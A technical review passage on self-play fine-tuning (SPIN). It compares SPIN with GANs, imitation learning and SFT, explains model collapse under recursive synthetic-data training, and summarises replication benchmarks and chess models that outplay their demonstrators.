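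The generator also learns only from its own outputs. If a text generator produces B once in a million samples and trains on batches of 64, B appears about once in 15,600 batches, so even a discriminator that strongly favours B almost never gets to reward it. In SPIN, one demonstration in ten is of type B, and the loss raises B's probability directly, however rarely the model produces it. At the start of each round, the SPIN gradient is a multiple of the SFT gradient, so it raises B's probability in the same way as likelihood training.

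Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator could collapse if it trained too long against an unchanged discriminator, because it maximizes its score by producing only the highest-scoring output. SPIN's KL penalty keeps any response from disappearing entirely, but the protection weakens as λ gets smaller. If one response scores one point below another, its probability relative to the other's falls by a factor of 1.2 at λ = 5 and 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

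SPIN also benefits from comparing responses in pairs. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) compares the original GAN loss with a paired loss, which scores a generated example relative to a real one. With the logistic function, the paired loss has the same form as SPIN's. On a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, the paired loss recovered all 1,000 and the original loss only 693. The KL divergence of the generator from the data was 0.08 with the paired loss and 0.93 with the original. The original loss did worse because it sometimes lets the generator get all its outputs classified as real by moving them just across a single boundary between real and fake. The paired loss compares them with real examples of every kind.

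Pairing did not stabilise training by itself. The paired and unpaired losses both diverged when the gradient penalty covered only real images, and both needed it on generated images too. The paired loss is therefore good evidence against one cause of mode dropping in SPIN, but it doesn't show that SPIN's updates converge.

### Text GANs against plain likelihood

GANs for text were meant to fix exposure bias, a weakness of likelihood training. During training, a language model predicts the next word of text written by people, but when it generates text, it continues from its own words, including its mistakes. A GAN avoids this mismatch by training on complete generated texts. Several early papers on text GANs reported better samples than likelihood training produced, but most of their evaluations did not measure diversity.

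*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) showed that judging models by sample quality alone is misleading. In one standard test, a fixed network generates the training text, and a model gets a lower, better score when its samples are more probable under that network. Four published adversarial models scored between 6.91 and 8.74, while a likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at the normal sampling temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50 without further training. At a temperature near zero it scored 4.58, but produced the same sequence over and over.

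Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature and compared models at equal diversity. On both synthetic text and news articles, the models trained by likelihood produced better text than the GANs at every level of diversity tested. The researchers gave their own GAN 300 tuning trials, six times as many as the likelihood model. The best GANs had small learning rates and long likelihood pretraining, so they probably stayed close to the pretrained model. The generator's entropy, a measure of the variety in its output, dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training started.

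A later system narrowed the gap. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reports that its model, ScratchGAN, did slightly better than likelihood training on one combined measure of quality and diversity. On another measure, the likelihood model's samples were more diverse.

Part of the GANs' difficulty is specific to their design. Words are discrete, so the gradient cannot pass from the discriminator through a sampled word to the generator. Many text GANs instead rely on noisy reward estimates from reinforcement learning. SPIN doesn't need these estimates because its loss depends directly on the probabilities the model gives to two known responses.

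The evaluation problem does apply to self-play. If self-play makes a model's outputs less varied, the model's scores may rise for the same reason they rise at a lower temperature, so comparisons with SFT also need to be checked at equal diversity.

### Matching an expert and surpassing one

Adversarial training had more success in control tasks, where an agent acts repeatedly and its actions affect what it faces next. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a method known as GAIL. Its discriminator compares the expert and the learner by their occupancy measures. An occupancy measure, ρ(s, a), records how often an agent is in state s and takes action a, with less weight on later steps. GAIL minimises

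JS(ρ_learner, ρ_expert) − λH

where H is the entropy of the learner's actions and λ is the weight on it, which Ho and Ermon set to zero for all but one task. An agent's expected cost is the sum of ρ(s, a) c(s, a), where c is the cost of each action in each state. Two agents with the same occupancy measure therefore perform equally well under any cost function. If GAIL succeeds perfectly, the learner performs exactly as well as the expert.

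Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling a humanoid robot. On the harder robot tasks other than reaching, it almost always achieved at least 70% of expert performance, on a scale where random actions score zero. On the humanoid task, it reached expert level with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning, the control counterpart of SFT, never got above 60%. On the reaching task, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

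GAIL beats behavioral cloning largely because it reduces compounding errors. A robot trained by cloning makes a small mistake, reaches a position the expert never visited, and then makes a larger mistake. Exposure bias is the equivalent problem in text, and Caccia and colleagues found that it mattered less than the difficulties of adversarial training. The humanoid result is therefore weak evidence that self-play from demonstrations should beat SFT on language.

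GAIL's objective cannot reward outperforming the expert because it considers practically every possible cost function, and any departure from the expert's behaviour, even making fewer mistakes, scores worse under at least one of them. To do better than the expert, a method needs information about which differences are improvements. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner can be guaranteed to outperform its demonstrator if it is told which features of behaviour are good and which are bad.

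Brown and colleagues' method, T-REX, gets this information from a ranking of the demonstrations. It fits a reward network r to the ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, where a demonstration's score is the sum of r over its states. An agent then learns to maximise r through reinforcement learning. If the demonstrations show a robot covering one, two and three metres, a reward that rises with distance explains the ranking, and it may keep rising at ten metres. A method whose only objective is to make the demonstrations look optimal does not favour such a reward.

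Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on Atari video games and three simulated robots that had to run forward as fast as possible. For the robots, they took demonstrations from early in another agent's training and ranked them by their true scores. One set for the robot HalfCheetah contained only the nine worst runs. Across the benchmarks, T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. Such poor demonstrations left plenty of room for improvement, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much rankings would add to good ones. But T-REX also worked when the ranking contained substantial errors, and when attempts were ranked only by the order in which a learner had produced them.

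D-REX, a follow-up by members of the same group, creates the ranking automatically. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. The reward learned from this ranking can then extend the trend to behaviour better than the original demonstrations.

SPIN also ranks each demonstration above the model's own response. But T-REX learns its reward once and keeps optimising it, while SPIN repeats the comparison every round. If one round carries the model past the demonstrations, the next still ranks the demonstrations higher and pulls the model back. This prevents lasting improvement, but it also corrects bad extrapolations. T-REX's fixed reward has no such correction. If the better demonstrations also happened to be longer, the agent could learn to prolong its behaviour instead of improving it.

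## What recursive training on synthetic data predicts

A GAN's generator trains against real examples throughout. In recursive training, each model instead learns from an earlier model's output, usually without any selection, and later training may include no real examples. Self-play also uses generated responses, so it might seem likely to degrade in the same way.

### How chance removes a behaviour

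In the earlier example, a behaviour that makes up 1% of responses has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of N = 100. If it is absent, the next model, or generation, loses it permanently. There is also a 26% chance that the sample contains two or more examples, which makes the behaviour more common. On average, its share stays at 1%.

Variety shrinks all the same. If the behaviour's share is p, the probability that two random responses differ in kind is 2p(1 − p). The share in the next generation, p′, has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N, so

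E[p′(1 − p′)] = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/N)

With N = 100, the expected value of p(1 − p) halves about every 69 generations. In any single run, only one kind of response eventually remains. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the chance of a given kind surviving equals its original share. The 1% behaviour therefore takes over in 1% of runs and disappears in the other 99%. About 73% of runs have lost it after five generations and 84% after ten.

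A sample of N responses will almost certainly include any behaviour much more common than 1/N, so larger samples preserve rarer behaviours. With 50,000 responses, a behaviour with a 1% chance of occurring in each response is almost certain to appear, but one that occurs once in 100,000 responses is missing from 61% of samples. For a language model, the relevant N can be much smaller than the number of responses in the dataset. If a behaviour appears only in answers to medical questions, and the dataset has 100 of those, N is closer to 100.

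Complete collapse to a single output takes far longer. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the number of generations is proportional to the number of examples, D, times the entropy of the original distribution. The entropy factor overstates the time when there are many kinds of output, because each example copies one from the previous generation and, by a standard result in population genetics, all D examples share a common ancestor only about 2D generations back. But with a quadrillion tokens of public text, either formula supports their conclusion that complete collapse poses virtually no present threat. Rare outputs can vanish long before complete collapse.

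### When each generation replaces the last

Shumailov and colleagues tested replacement on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations became the training set for the next generation. They continued this process for nine generations in each of five separate runs.

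They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on real text, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real text had reduced it from 115 to 34. Schaeffer and colleagues read the results as showing that when later generations trained without real text, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance degraded only slightly.

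The later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Besides sampling error, the decoding method is another possible cause. The models generated continuations by beam search, which looks for the most probable text and so discards rare continuations even if the model is perfect. A consistent bias of this kind can do much more damage than chance. Suppose 10% of responses are of type B, and each generation samples at a temperature of 0.9, which divides B's log-odds by 0.9. B's share falls to 2.4% after five generations and 0.2% after ten, however large the sample. With unbiased samples of 50,000, B's share would typically change by only about 0.4 percentage points over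 ten generations.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) varied this bias in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. They trained one series of image generators on faces and another on handwritten digits. The first model in each series learned from real images, either 70,000 photographs of faces or 60,000 digits, and each later model learned only from its predecessor's images. They measured quality by how many generated images resembled real ones, and diversity by how many real images fell within the generator's range.

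With unbiased sampling, quality and diversity both fell. Faint cross-hatching in the faces grew stronger with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. When sampling favoured typical images, quality held up but diversity fell faster, until the digit images clustered around a single set of ten.

Keeping the original photographs in every training set only slowed the decline, while adding new real data in each generation prevented it. With new data, performance settled at a level that did not depend on the first model, and moderate amounts of synthetic data even helped. But in simulations with 10% real data, even a slight sampling bias made further increases in dataset size almost useless.

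### When old data stay in the training set

Developers rarely delete old data when they add new data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacement with accumulation. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model generated a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it. Every generation started from a newly initialised network.

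The loss on held-out stories rose over the generations at every model size under replacement, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. The accumulating models also had more data, so a further test used purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. The loss still rose, though more slowly, which suggests that both the size of the dataset and keeping the original stories mattered.

Linear regression shows why. Each generation fits a model with d coefficients to T examples, then produces new labels with noise of variance σ². The test error of the nth model is

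replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Under replacement, the noise in each generation adds the same amount of squared error. Under accumulation, the nth dataset makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise moves the coefficients 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much squared error. If the dataset is purely synthetic but grows, the nth generation adds roughly 1/n as much. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

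| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with a growing dataset | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

The same reasoning applies to rare behaviours, by this reference's own calculation. If each generation adds N responses to the data, the nth generation multiplies the expected p(1 − p) by 1 − 1/(Nn²), compared with 1 − 1/N under replacement. With N = 100, all generations together remove only 1.6% of it, whereas replacement eventually removes all of it. Accumulation preserves every behaviour in the original data, because its examples remain, but cannot restore one that the original sample missed.

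This calculation assumes that models reproduce proportions exactly, which real networks do not. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator, on photographs of celebrities. With accumulated data, the output still varied in major features such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses, and the error kept rising slowly. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

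Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data*, asked how much real data is enough. Let ρ be the number of synthetic examples for each real one. They prove that a model that starts close enough to the best available model converges to it if

ρ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the best available model and the data, α measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at that model, and L limits how much this curvature varies between examples. If the best model matches the data perfectly, ε is zero, and the condition requires synthetic examples to make up less than a third of the total.

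The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With unlimited samples and an exact fit, each generation would multiply the distance from p_data by ρ/(1 + ρ), which is below one for any ratio. Equal amounts of real and synthetic data would halve the distance each time. In the experiments, training on faces was stable when ρ was below 0.5, and training on CIFAR-10 was stable even at 1. Training only on synthetic images diverged on both datasets.

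Schaeffer and colleagues object that these models start from their predecessors' weights, which developers of frontier models do not do in pretraining. Self-play does train each model from its predecessor's weights, so the assumption fits self-play better than pretraining.

### Why the dispute continues

Papers from 2026 still reach conflicting conclusions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that preventing it takes more human data than earlier work implied. But in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), image generators remained stable when 90% of each training set was fresh data.

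Some of the conflict comes from differing definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight, which they sort into three groups: rising error on real data, distortion of the distribution, and smaller gains from additional data. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports one of the most alarming results in the third group, a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that synthetic data can halt progress even when it makes up only 0.1% of the total.

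A simple example shows how 0.1% synthetic data could matter. Suppose a behaviour makes up 10% of real data and never appears in the synthetic data. If 0.1% of the dataset is synthetic, the estimated share is 9.99%, however large the dataset. This error of 0.01 percentage points is smaller than the sampling error until the dataset reaches about 9 million examples. After that, more data of the same mix barely helps, but the estimate is already almost exactly right. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that error stays bounded.

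Averages over many runs can also mislead. When a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, the average squared drift of its mean grows without limit because a few extreme runs dominate the average. In almost every run, however, the spread shrinks to zero and the drift stops. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the typical single run is the better guide, since developers of large language models cannot afford many runs.

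Other disagreements are about facts. Sampling error shrinks as datasets grow, but *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* cites several studies in which larger datasets or larger models made collapse worse. Systematic errors are a more plausible cause in those studies. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) isolates one such error, truncation of the diffusion process, and shows that this error alone makes image generators drift away from the data.

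Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error when models train on a growing mix of real and synthetic data. They do expect some rare data to be lost, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly. Average loss is a poor measure of this, because it rises by only about 0.0002 per response when a behaviour's share falls from 0.1% to 0.05%.

### Minority groups and rare language

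*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that demographic gaps in language models widened over successive generations of recursive training before standard measures of performance clearly worsened. In one set of tests, a bias score called SOFA rose from 0.5 to 0.78, while the models' accuracy at predicting people's occupations stayed fairly stable in the early generations. Next-token prediction on the training distribution continued to improve.

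Recursive training mostly strengthened associations that were already in the human-written text. Sampling error alone does not explain this, because on average it does not change how common a behaviour is. A consistent bias toward common patterns, like that of low-temperature sampling, would explain it.

Dialects may be at risk for both reasons. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) notes that the words and constructions that make a dialect distinctive are often rare in text collections. They are therefore the kind of low-probability events that recursive training tends to remove. This is an inference from the general mechanism, and measuring dialect features over several generations of training would provide stronger evidence.

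### Own output as a positive or negative example

All these experiments use the model's own output as positive examples, which training makes more likely. SPIN instead uses that output as negative examples and reuses the demonstrations as positive examples in every round, so the replacement result does not apply directly.

Suppose B makes up a fraction *a* of the demonstrations and a fraction *b* of the responses sampled from the model. Pairs whose two responses are the same kind cancel in SPIN's loss, so each round initially shifts B's log-odds in proportion to *a* − *b*. If chance leaves B out of the sampled responses, *b* is zero and training makes B more likely, whereas under replacement B would be eliminated.

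SPIN also discourages artefacts instead of amplifying them. The cross-hatching in the faces generated in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments grew because each generator learned to imitate its predecessor's flaws. In SPIN, a flaw that is absent from the demonstrations helps to distinguish the model's outputs from them, so training makes that flaw less likely.

However, the demonstrations are also a sample. If 100 relevant demonstrations happen to contain no B, then a is zero in every round, and SPIN makes B less likely whenever the model produces it. This loss happens once, when developers collect the data, and it also affects SFT on the same demonstrations. If a stronger model wrote the demonstrations, the target also lacks anything that model had already lost.

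The table compares the loops when a behaviour B is missing from the model's own samples in one round, assuming that models trained by imitation fit their data exactly.

| Loop | Role of the model's own output | What returns each round | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Positive | Nothing | Disappears |
| Accumulation | Positive | All earlier data | Becomes rarer but survives |
| SPIN | Negative | Demonstrations | Becomes more likely |
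| SFT on selected outputs | Positive | Nothing, unless developers add real data | Disappears |
| Preference training on pairs | Winner positive, loser negative | Reference model, if there is a KL penalty | No direct update |

The sampling argument applies fully to SFT on selected outputs, because a picker can't choose a response that the model didn't generate. Human data that include B can keep B from being lost, just as they can in the loops without selection.

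Preference training on pairs removes responses less abruptly. A response outside the sampled pairs has no term of its own in the loss, so a single unlucky round does not remove it. But without human data or a reference model, nothing restores a response that has become less likely, and chance differences in which responses appear and win can add up over many rounds. A KL penalty limits this drift.

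A model's own output can serve as a negative example even when no demonstrations are used alongside it. *Neon* (2025) improves image generators by moving them in the opposite direction from the change self-training would cause. Suppose a model trained on data with 10% B produces only 8%, and training on its own output would lower this to 6.4%. Reversing that change raises B from 8% to 9.6%. This works because self-training repeats the kind of error made in the original training. Random sampling errors have no consistent direction, so reversing them would not help.

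Training on positive examples can still bring large gains before it fails. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that when models learned from labels they generated themselves, their performance improved significantly and later collapsed. Taking the labels from a stable base model instead of the continuously updated one reduced the risk of collapse. Performance peaked at nearly the same training step on different test sets, so a small set of questions with known answers was enough to show when to stop training.

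## Experiments with demonstrations as the target

In theory, SPIN stops when the model matches its demonstrations. The published experiments last only three to six rounds and mostly track benchmark scores, so they show how much a model improves over those rounds but give less direct evidence about where it would stop.

### The original SPIN results

Chen and colleagues published the first experiment in early 2024. They started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a model with about 7 billion parameters that Hugging Face had made by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 chatbot conversations. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts and their demonstrations from the same set, using only the first exchange of each conversation. They ran four rounds of SPIN and scored each model on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking.

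| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | One more pass of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 | 57.76 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 | 44.39 |
| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 74.19 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 | 75.77 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 | 25.85 |
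| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 82.85 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 | 81.69 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 | 57.89 |
| Average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | 57.23 |

The average rose by 5 points, with GSM8k and TruthfulQA accounting for more than three quarters of the gain. Scores on MMLU and Winogrande fell slightly. In the control, shown in the last column, another pass of SFT over all 200,000 conversations lowered the average, so extra training on the demonstrations does not explain the improvement. Extending the first round of SPIN also scored lower than running a second round, which suggests that the model benefits from training against new responses from its updated version.

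The gain shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 in the next three. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had reached a limiting point, as their theorem predicts. But they cut the peak learning rate to a fifth after the second round and raised λ fiftyfold for the fourth. Both changes reduce how far the model moves in each round, so the gains could have shrunk even if the model was still far from its target.

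The network itself could still improve after SPIN. Further training with DPO, on about 62,000 pairs of responses rated by GPT-4, raised the average by another 0.89 points to 64.05. Applying DPO directly to the same starting model, without SPIN, raised the average by 3.17 points to 61.31. DPO added much less after SPIN, probably because the model had already learned some of the same things.

These results are now dated. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from 2025, answers 85% of GSM8k questions correctly without self-play, compared with 39% for the final SPIN model.

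### ChatGPT as the demonstrator

ChatGPT wrote the demonstrations that Chen and colleagues describe as human data. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023), which introduced UltraChat, explains that two copies of ChatGPT produced the dialogues, one playing the user and the other answering. The ceiling in this experiment was therefore ChatGPT's distribution of answers, and SPIN trained a small model to imitate a stronger one.

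The experiment shows that SPIN can improve on an SFT model, which is the weakest of the three senses of exceeding the demonstrations. Comparing the SPIN-trained model's responses with ChatGPT's on the same new prompts would test whether it beats the average demonstration, and comparing the two models' scores on the six leaderboard tests would test whether it beats its demonstrator there. Neither Chen and colleagues nor the later studies of SPIN made either comparison.

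A few published responses show what the model picked up from ChatGPT. One prompt is a question about how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of nearby towns. The demonstration includes a disclaimer about having no access to the latest data and suggests looking at local government statistics. The starting model refers to "the given material", although the prompt contains none. After one round of SPIN, the model gives a similar disclaimer but goes on to describe the town's economy. After three rounds, it begins with the same disclaimer and then cites a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC, with projected growth of 2.3% a year for Horsham and 2.8% for the region.

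The model learned the demonstration's opening sentence but not its decision to decline. If the figures are invented, the response has the same fault as the made-up percentages for Southampton that SPIN was supposed to discourage. Other responses did improve. When asked whether two addresses in Bonn are the same place, the model wrongly said yes at the start and after one round, then correctly said no after the second and third. The model's TruthfulQA score also rose by 11 points over the whole run, so the Horsham answer is not evidence that the model became less truthful overall. Comparing how often the model and the demonstrations decline to answer would show whether SPIN preserves this behaviour.

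A response from Li and colleagues' experiments with SPIF follows a similar pattern. The prompt asks for the best place to try traditional sweets in Jaipur, and the demonstration names a shop that it says has been in business for over 300 years. Before training, the model recommends a market area. After one round, it names a "Jaipur Sweet Shop" on a particular street corner and gives it a history of over 100 years. The model has learned to name a specific, long-established shop, but the demonstrations cannot teach it all the facts available to ChatGPT. Imitating confident answers from a better-informed demonstrator can make a model more likely to invent details.

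### Later comparisons with SFT

Other researchers soon found SPIN less reliable. In 2024, Alami and colleagues tested variants of it on Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google. They compared two versions of α-SPIN, both with a weak pull towards the base model. When the losing responses came from the last two models, the leaderboard average rose from 46.65 after the first round to 47.60 after the third. When the responses came only from the latest model, the average rose from 46.63 to 46.69. SPIN's official code also uses the last two models, which may have contributed to the original results.

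A stronger pull towards the base model (α below 0.8) kept the trained model so close to it that scores hardly improved from round to round. Taking losing responses from all earlier models led to slightly better writing but slightly worse reasoning on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

Wang and colleagues reran SPIN for their paper on T-SPIN, again starting from Zephyr-7B-SFT but using ten tests. The average score peaked at 41.14 after three rounds and fell to 40.62 after five. It changed little between those rounds because gains on some tests offset losses on others. MMLU dropped from 57.74 to 53.59, while IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, rose from 14.46 to 22.88.

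Their SFT results also differ sharply from those of Chen and colleagues. Training on the full 200,000 conversations raised the GSM8k score from 25.85 to 42.25, whereas another pass of SFT in the original experiment lowered it slightly. Two passes over just the 50,000 demonstrations that SPIN used gave an average of 40.65 on the ten tests, almost the same as SPIN after five rounds. The learning rate and other training settings may explain the difference. If so, SPIN's original advantage came partly from a weak SFT baseline.

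Replication has practical obstacles too. On their code page, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) warn that Hugging Face has since updated the starting model and that scores vary with the version of the evaluation software. They also replaced incorrect datasets they had uploaded.

*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes SPIN as a baseline for its method, TPAW, which uses the three most recent models both as opponents and as references. Starting from an SFT version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, SPIN improved in each of four rounds but finished below DPO, at 57.61 against 58.55. On a harder set of six tests, SPIN's best score, 14.34 after the third round, was higher than DPO's 13.50.

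The most careful comparison is Li and colleagues' 2026 study of SPIF. They trained three models on 50,000 UltraChat examples, with five random seeds per method, and compared SFT directly with self-play from the same base models. The table combines their results with the earlier ones. Scores are comparable only within a row because the tests differ. The last three rows average the published scores on ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande.

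| Experiment and model | Start | SPIN, best round | SPIN, last round | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Zephyr-7B | 58.14 | 63.16 | 63.16 | 57.23 |
| T-SPIN study, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 41.14 | 40.62 | 40.65 |
| SPACE study, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 49.33 | 48.57 | – |
| TPAW study, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.28 | 57.61 | 57.61 | – |
| SPIF study, Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.78 | 64.78 | 64.88 |
| SPIF study, Mistral-7B | 63.16 | 64.47 | 64.47 | 64.30 |
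| SPIF study, Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 73.44 | 73.35 | 73.29 |

SPIN finished above its starting point in every row, but in the experiments after the original one it never gained much more than 2 points. In the four later rows with an SFT score, SPIN's last round scored between 0.10 points below SFT and 0.17 above it. The published averages don't include a measure of spread across seeds, so differences this small are not evidence that either method is better. The two methods differ more on individual tests. On Qwen3-4B, SPIN scored 68.32 on HellaSwag and SFT 69.68, while SPIN was slightly ahead on ARC and Winogrande.

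Mathematics might be an exception. In a separate test on GSM8k, SPIN beat SFT by 0.64 points with Qwen3-4B and by 2.19 points with Mistral-7B. But in the SPACE study, five rounds of SPIN lowered Mistral-7B's GSM8k score from 37.68 to 34.70, so the benefit depends on the training setup.

The newer methods beat SFT by more than SPIN did. After three rounds, SPIF led SFT by 1.8 points on Qwen3-4B, 1.2 on Mistral-7B and 0.7 on Qwen3-14B, while SPACE led by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. However, the researchers in each study had a new method to promote. Li and colleagues ran SPIN with its recommended settings, which its inventors had chosen for a different model, and may have tuned SPIF more closely to the models in the comparison.

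In an ablation, researchers removed SPIF's extra penalty on the change from one model to the next. SPIF's average benchmark score on Qwen3-4B fell from 66.67 to 66.04, still well above SPIN's 64.78. The penalty may keep the changes small, but most of SPIF's improvement over SPIN seems to come from something else.

### Closer to the demonstrations or further away

Better scores need not mean that a model has moved closer to p_data. A more direct measure is the change in KL divergence over a round, which is

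KL(p_data‖p_θ) − KL(p_data‖p_t) = −E_data[log(p_θ(y | x)/p_t(y | x))]

The right-hand side is the negative of the demonstrations' average score under SPIN, divided by λ. If that average score is below zero, the model has moved away from the demonstrations, as measured by the quantity that SFT minimises.

Wang and colleagues found in their SPACE study that the demonstrations' score fell in this way in SPIN's first round, and Li and colleagues also found this decline in SPIN in their TPAW study. The convergence guarantees do not rule it out, because they assume exact updates and unlimited data. The decline means that SPIN can raise benchmark scores without bringing the model closer to its target.

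Under SPACE the demonstrations' score rose, so the model moved closer to them as its performance improved. Its average climbed from 48.42 to 52.43 over five rounds, with no late decline. Generating three or seven responses per demonstration instead of one raised the first-round average from 50.18 to more than 51. By the third round, the averages for one, three and seven responses were 51.83, 51.83 and 51.75. Extra responses sped up early progress but brought no lasting advantage, as one would expect if the demonstrations set the limit.

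A model that matched the distribution of its demonstrations exactly would, on average, give them the same probability as its own samples. The T-SPIN study found that in the second round of SPIN, the demonstrations were less probable than the model's responses. Unless this difference came from sampling at a temperature below 1, the model had not reached p_data. Under T-SPIN, the demonstrations were more probable than the responses, so that model did not match p_data. Yet its benchmark score reached 43.47 after five rounds, more than 2 points above SPIN's best. Nearly nine tenths of its gain over the starting model came from GSM8k and IFEval. Exact T-SPIN updates would move a model away from p_data, so this gain is further evidence that a model's benchmark score can improve without a closer match to p_data.

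Li and colleagues' gradient measurements for SPIN are also easy to misread, because a tiny gradient doesn't necessarily mean that the model has reached its target. The gradient norm, which measures how strongly the loss pushes on the model's parameters, started near 10⁴ and quickly fell to about 10⁻⁴, while SPIF's stayed between 10 and 100. But SPIN's logistic loss also goes flat once the model can easily separate the pairs it trains on. If flattening alone caused the drop, the log-ratios of a typical pair would differ by about 190 at λ = 0.1, or roughly one unit per token for responses of 200 tokens. The model would then have learned to tell almost all the training pairs apart, whereas a model that had reached its target would be unable to distinguish its responses from the demonstrations.

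SPIF gives the clearest evidence of a plateau. Li and colleagues ran it for six rounds on Qwen3-4B with the same settings throughout, so a shrinking learning rate between rounds cannot explain why the average score levelled off after the third. They interpret the plateau as the limit of imitation. The result is consistent with this, but how the plateau score compares with ChatGPT's is unknown. The model may instead have stopped improving because it is too small to represent ChatGPT's distribution, or because 50,000 examples do not teach it enough about new prompts.

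### Chess models that beat the players they copied

The clearest case of a model outperforming the people it imitated involves no self-play. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games from Lichess, an online chess server. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in written records of games, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. The researchers rated each model on 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three levels of strength.

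At a sampling temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500. This made the model with the 1000 limit about 500 points stronger than the best players it had learned from. At a temperature of 1, neither model showed this advantage. The third model did not exceed its limit of 1500 at any temperature.

A short proof explains the role of temperature. Suppose each of k demonstrators is equally likely to answer any given prompt. An exact copy then gives each response the average of the probabilities that the demonstrators give it, so its expected reward is the average of theirs:

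R(f̂) = [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)]/k

A model that exactly copies the demonstration distribution and is sampled at temperature 1 matches the demonstrators' average performance, so it cannot beat the best demonstrator. The same limit applies to a SPIN model that has converged to p_data. Lowering the temperature removes the limit because it changes the distribution.

Low temperature can even help a model outperform a single demonstrator. For example, a player might choose at random among ten moves 80% of the time and play the best move the rest of the time. This player makes the best move 28% of the time and each of the other nine 8% of the time. A model that learns these probabilities and always chooses the most probable move will play the best move every time.

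By the same reasoning, a few experts can outvote many beginners. If one player in ten knows the right move and the others guess at random among ten moves, the right move gets 19% of the choices and each wrong move gets 9%. This fails if the beginners favour the same wrong move.

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. This makes sense in chess, where a weak player may make reasonable moves for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder that other players might not make. The researchers attribute the third model's failure to less diverse data, which gives the majority vote less to correct.

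Lowering the temperature reduces the variety of a model's responses. If a model gives response A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds and cuts B's share to 1.2%. This loss matters little in chess if the only aim is to win, although the model no longer plays like the people it learned from. On a question of taste, the same setting would nearly eliminate a minority view.

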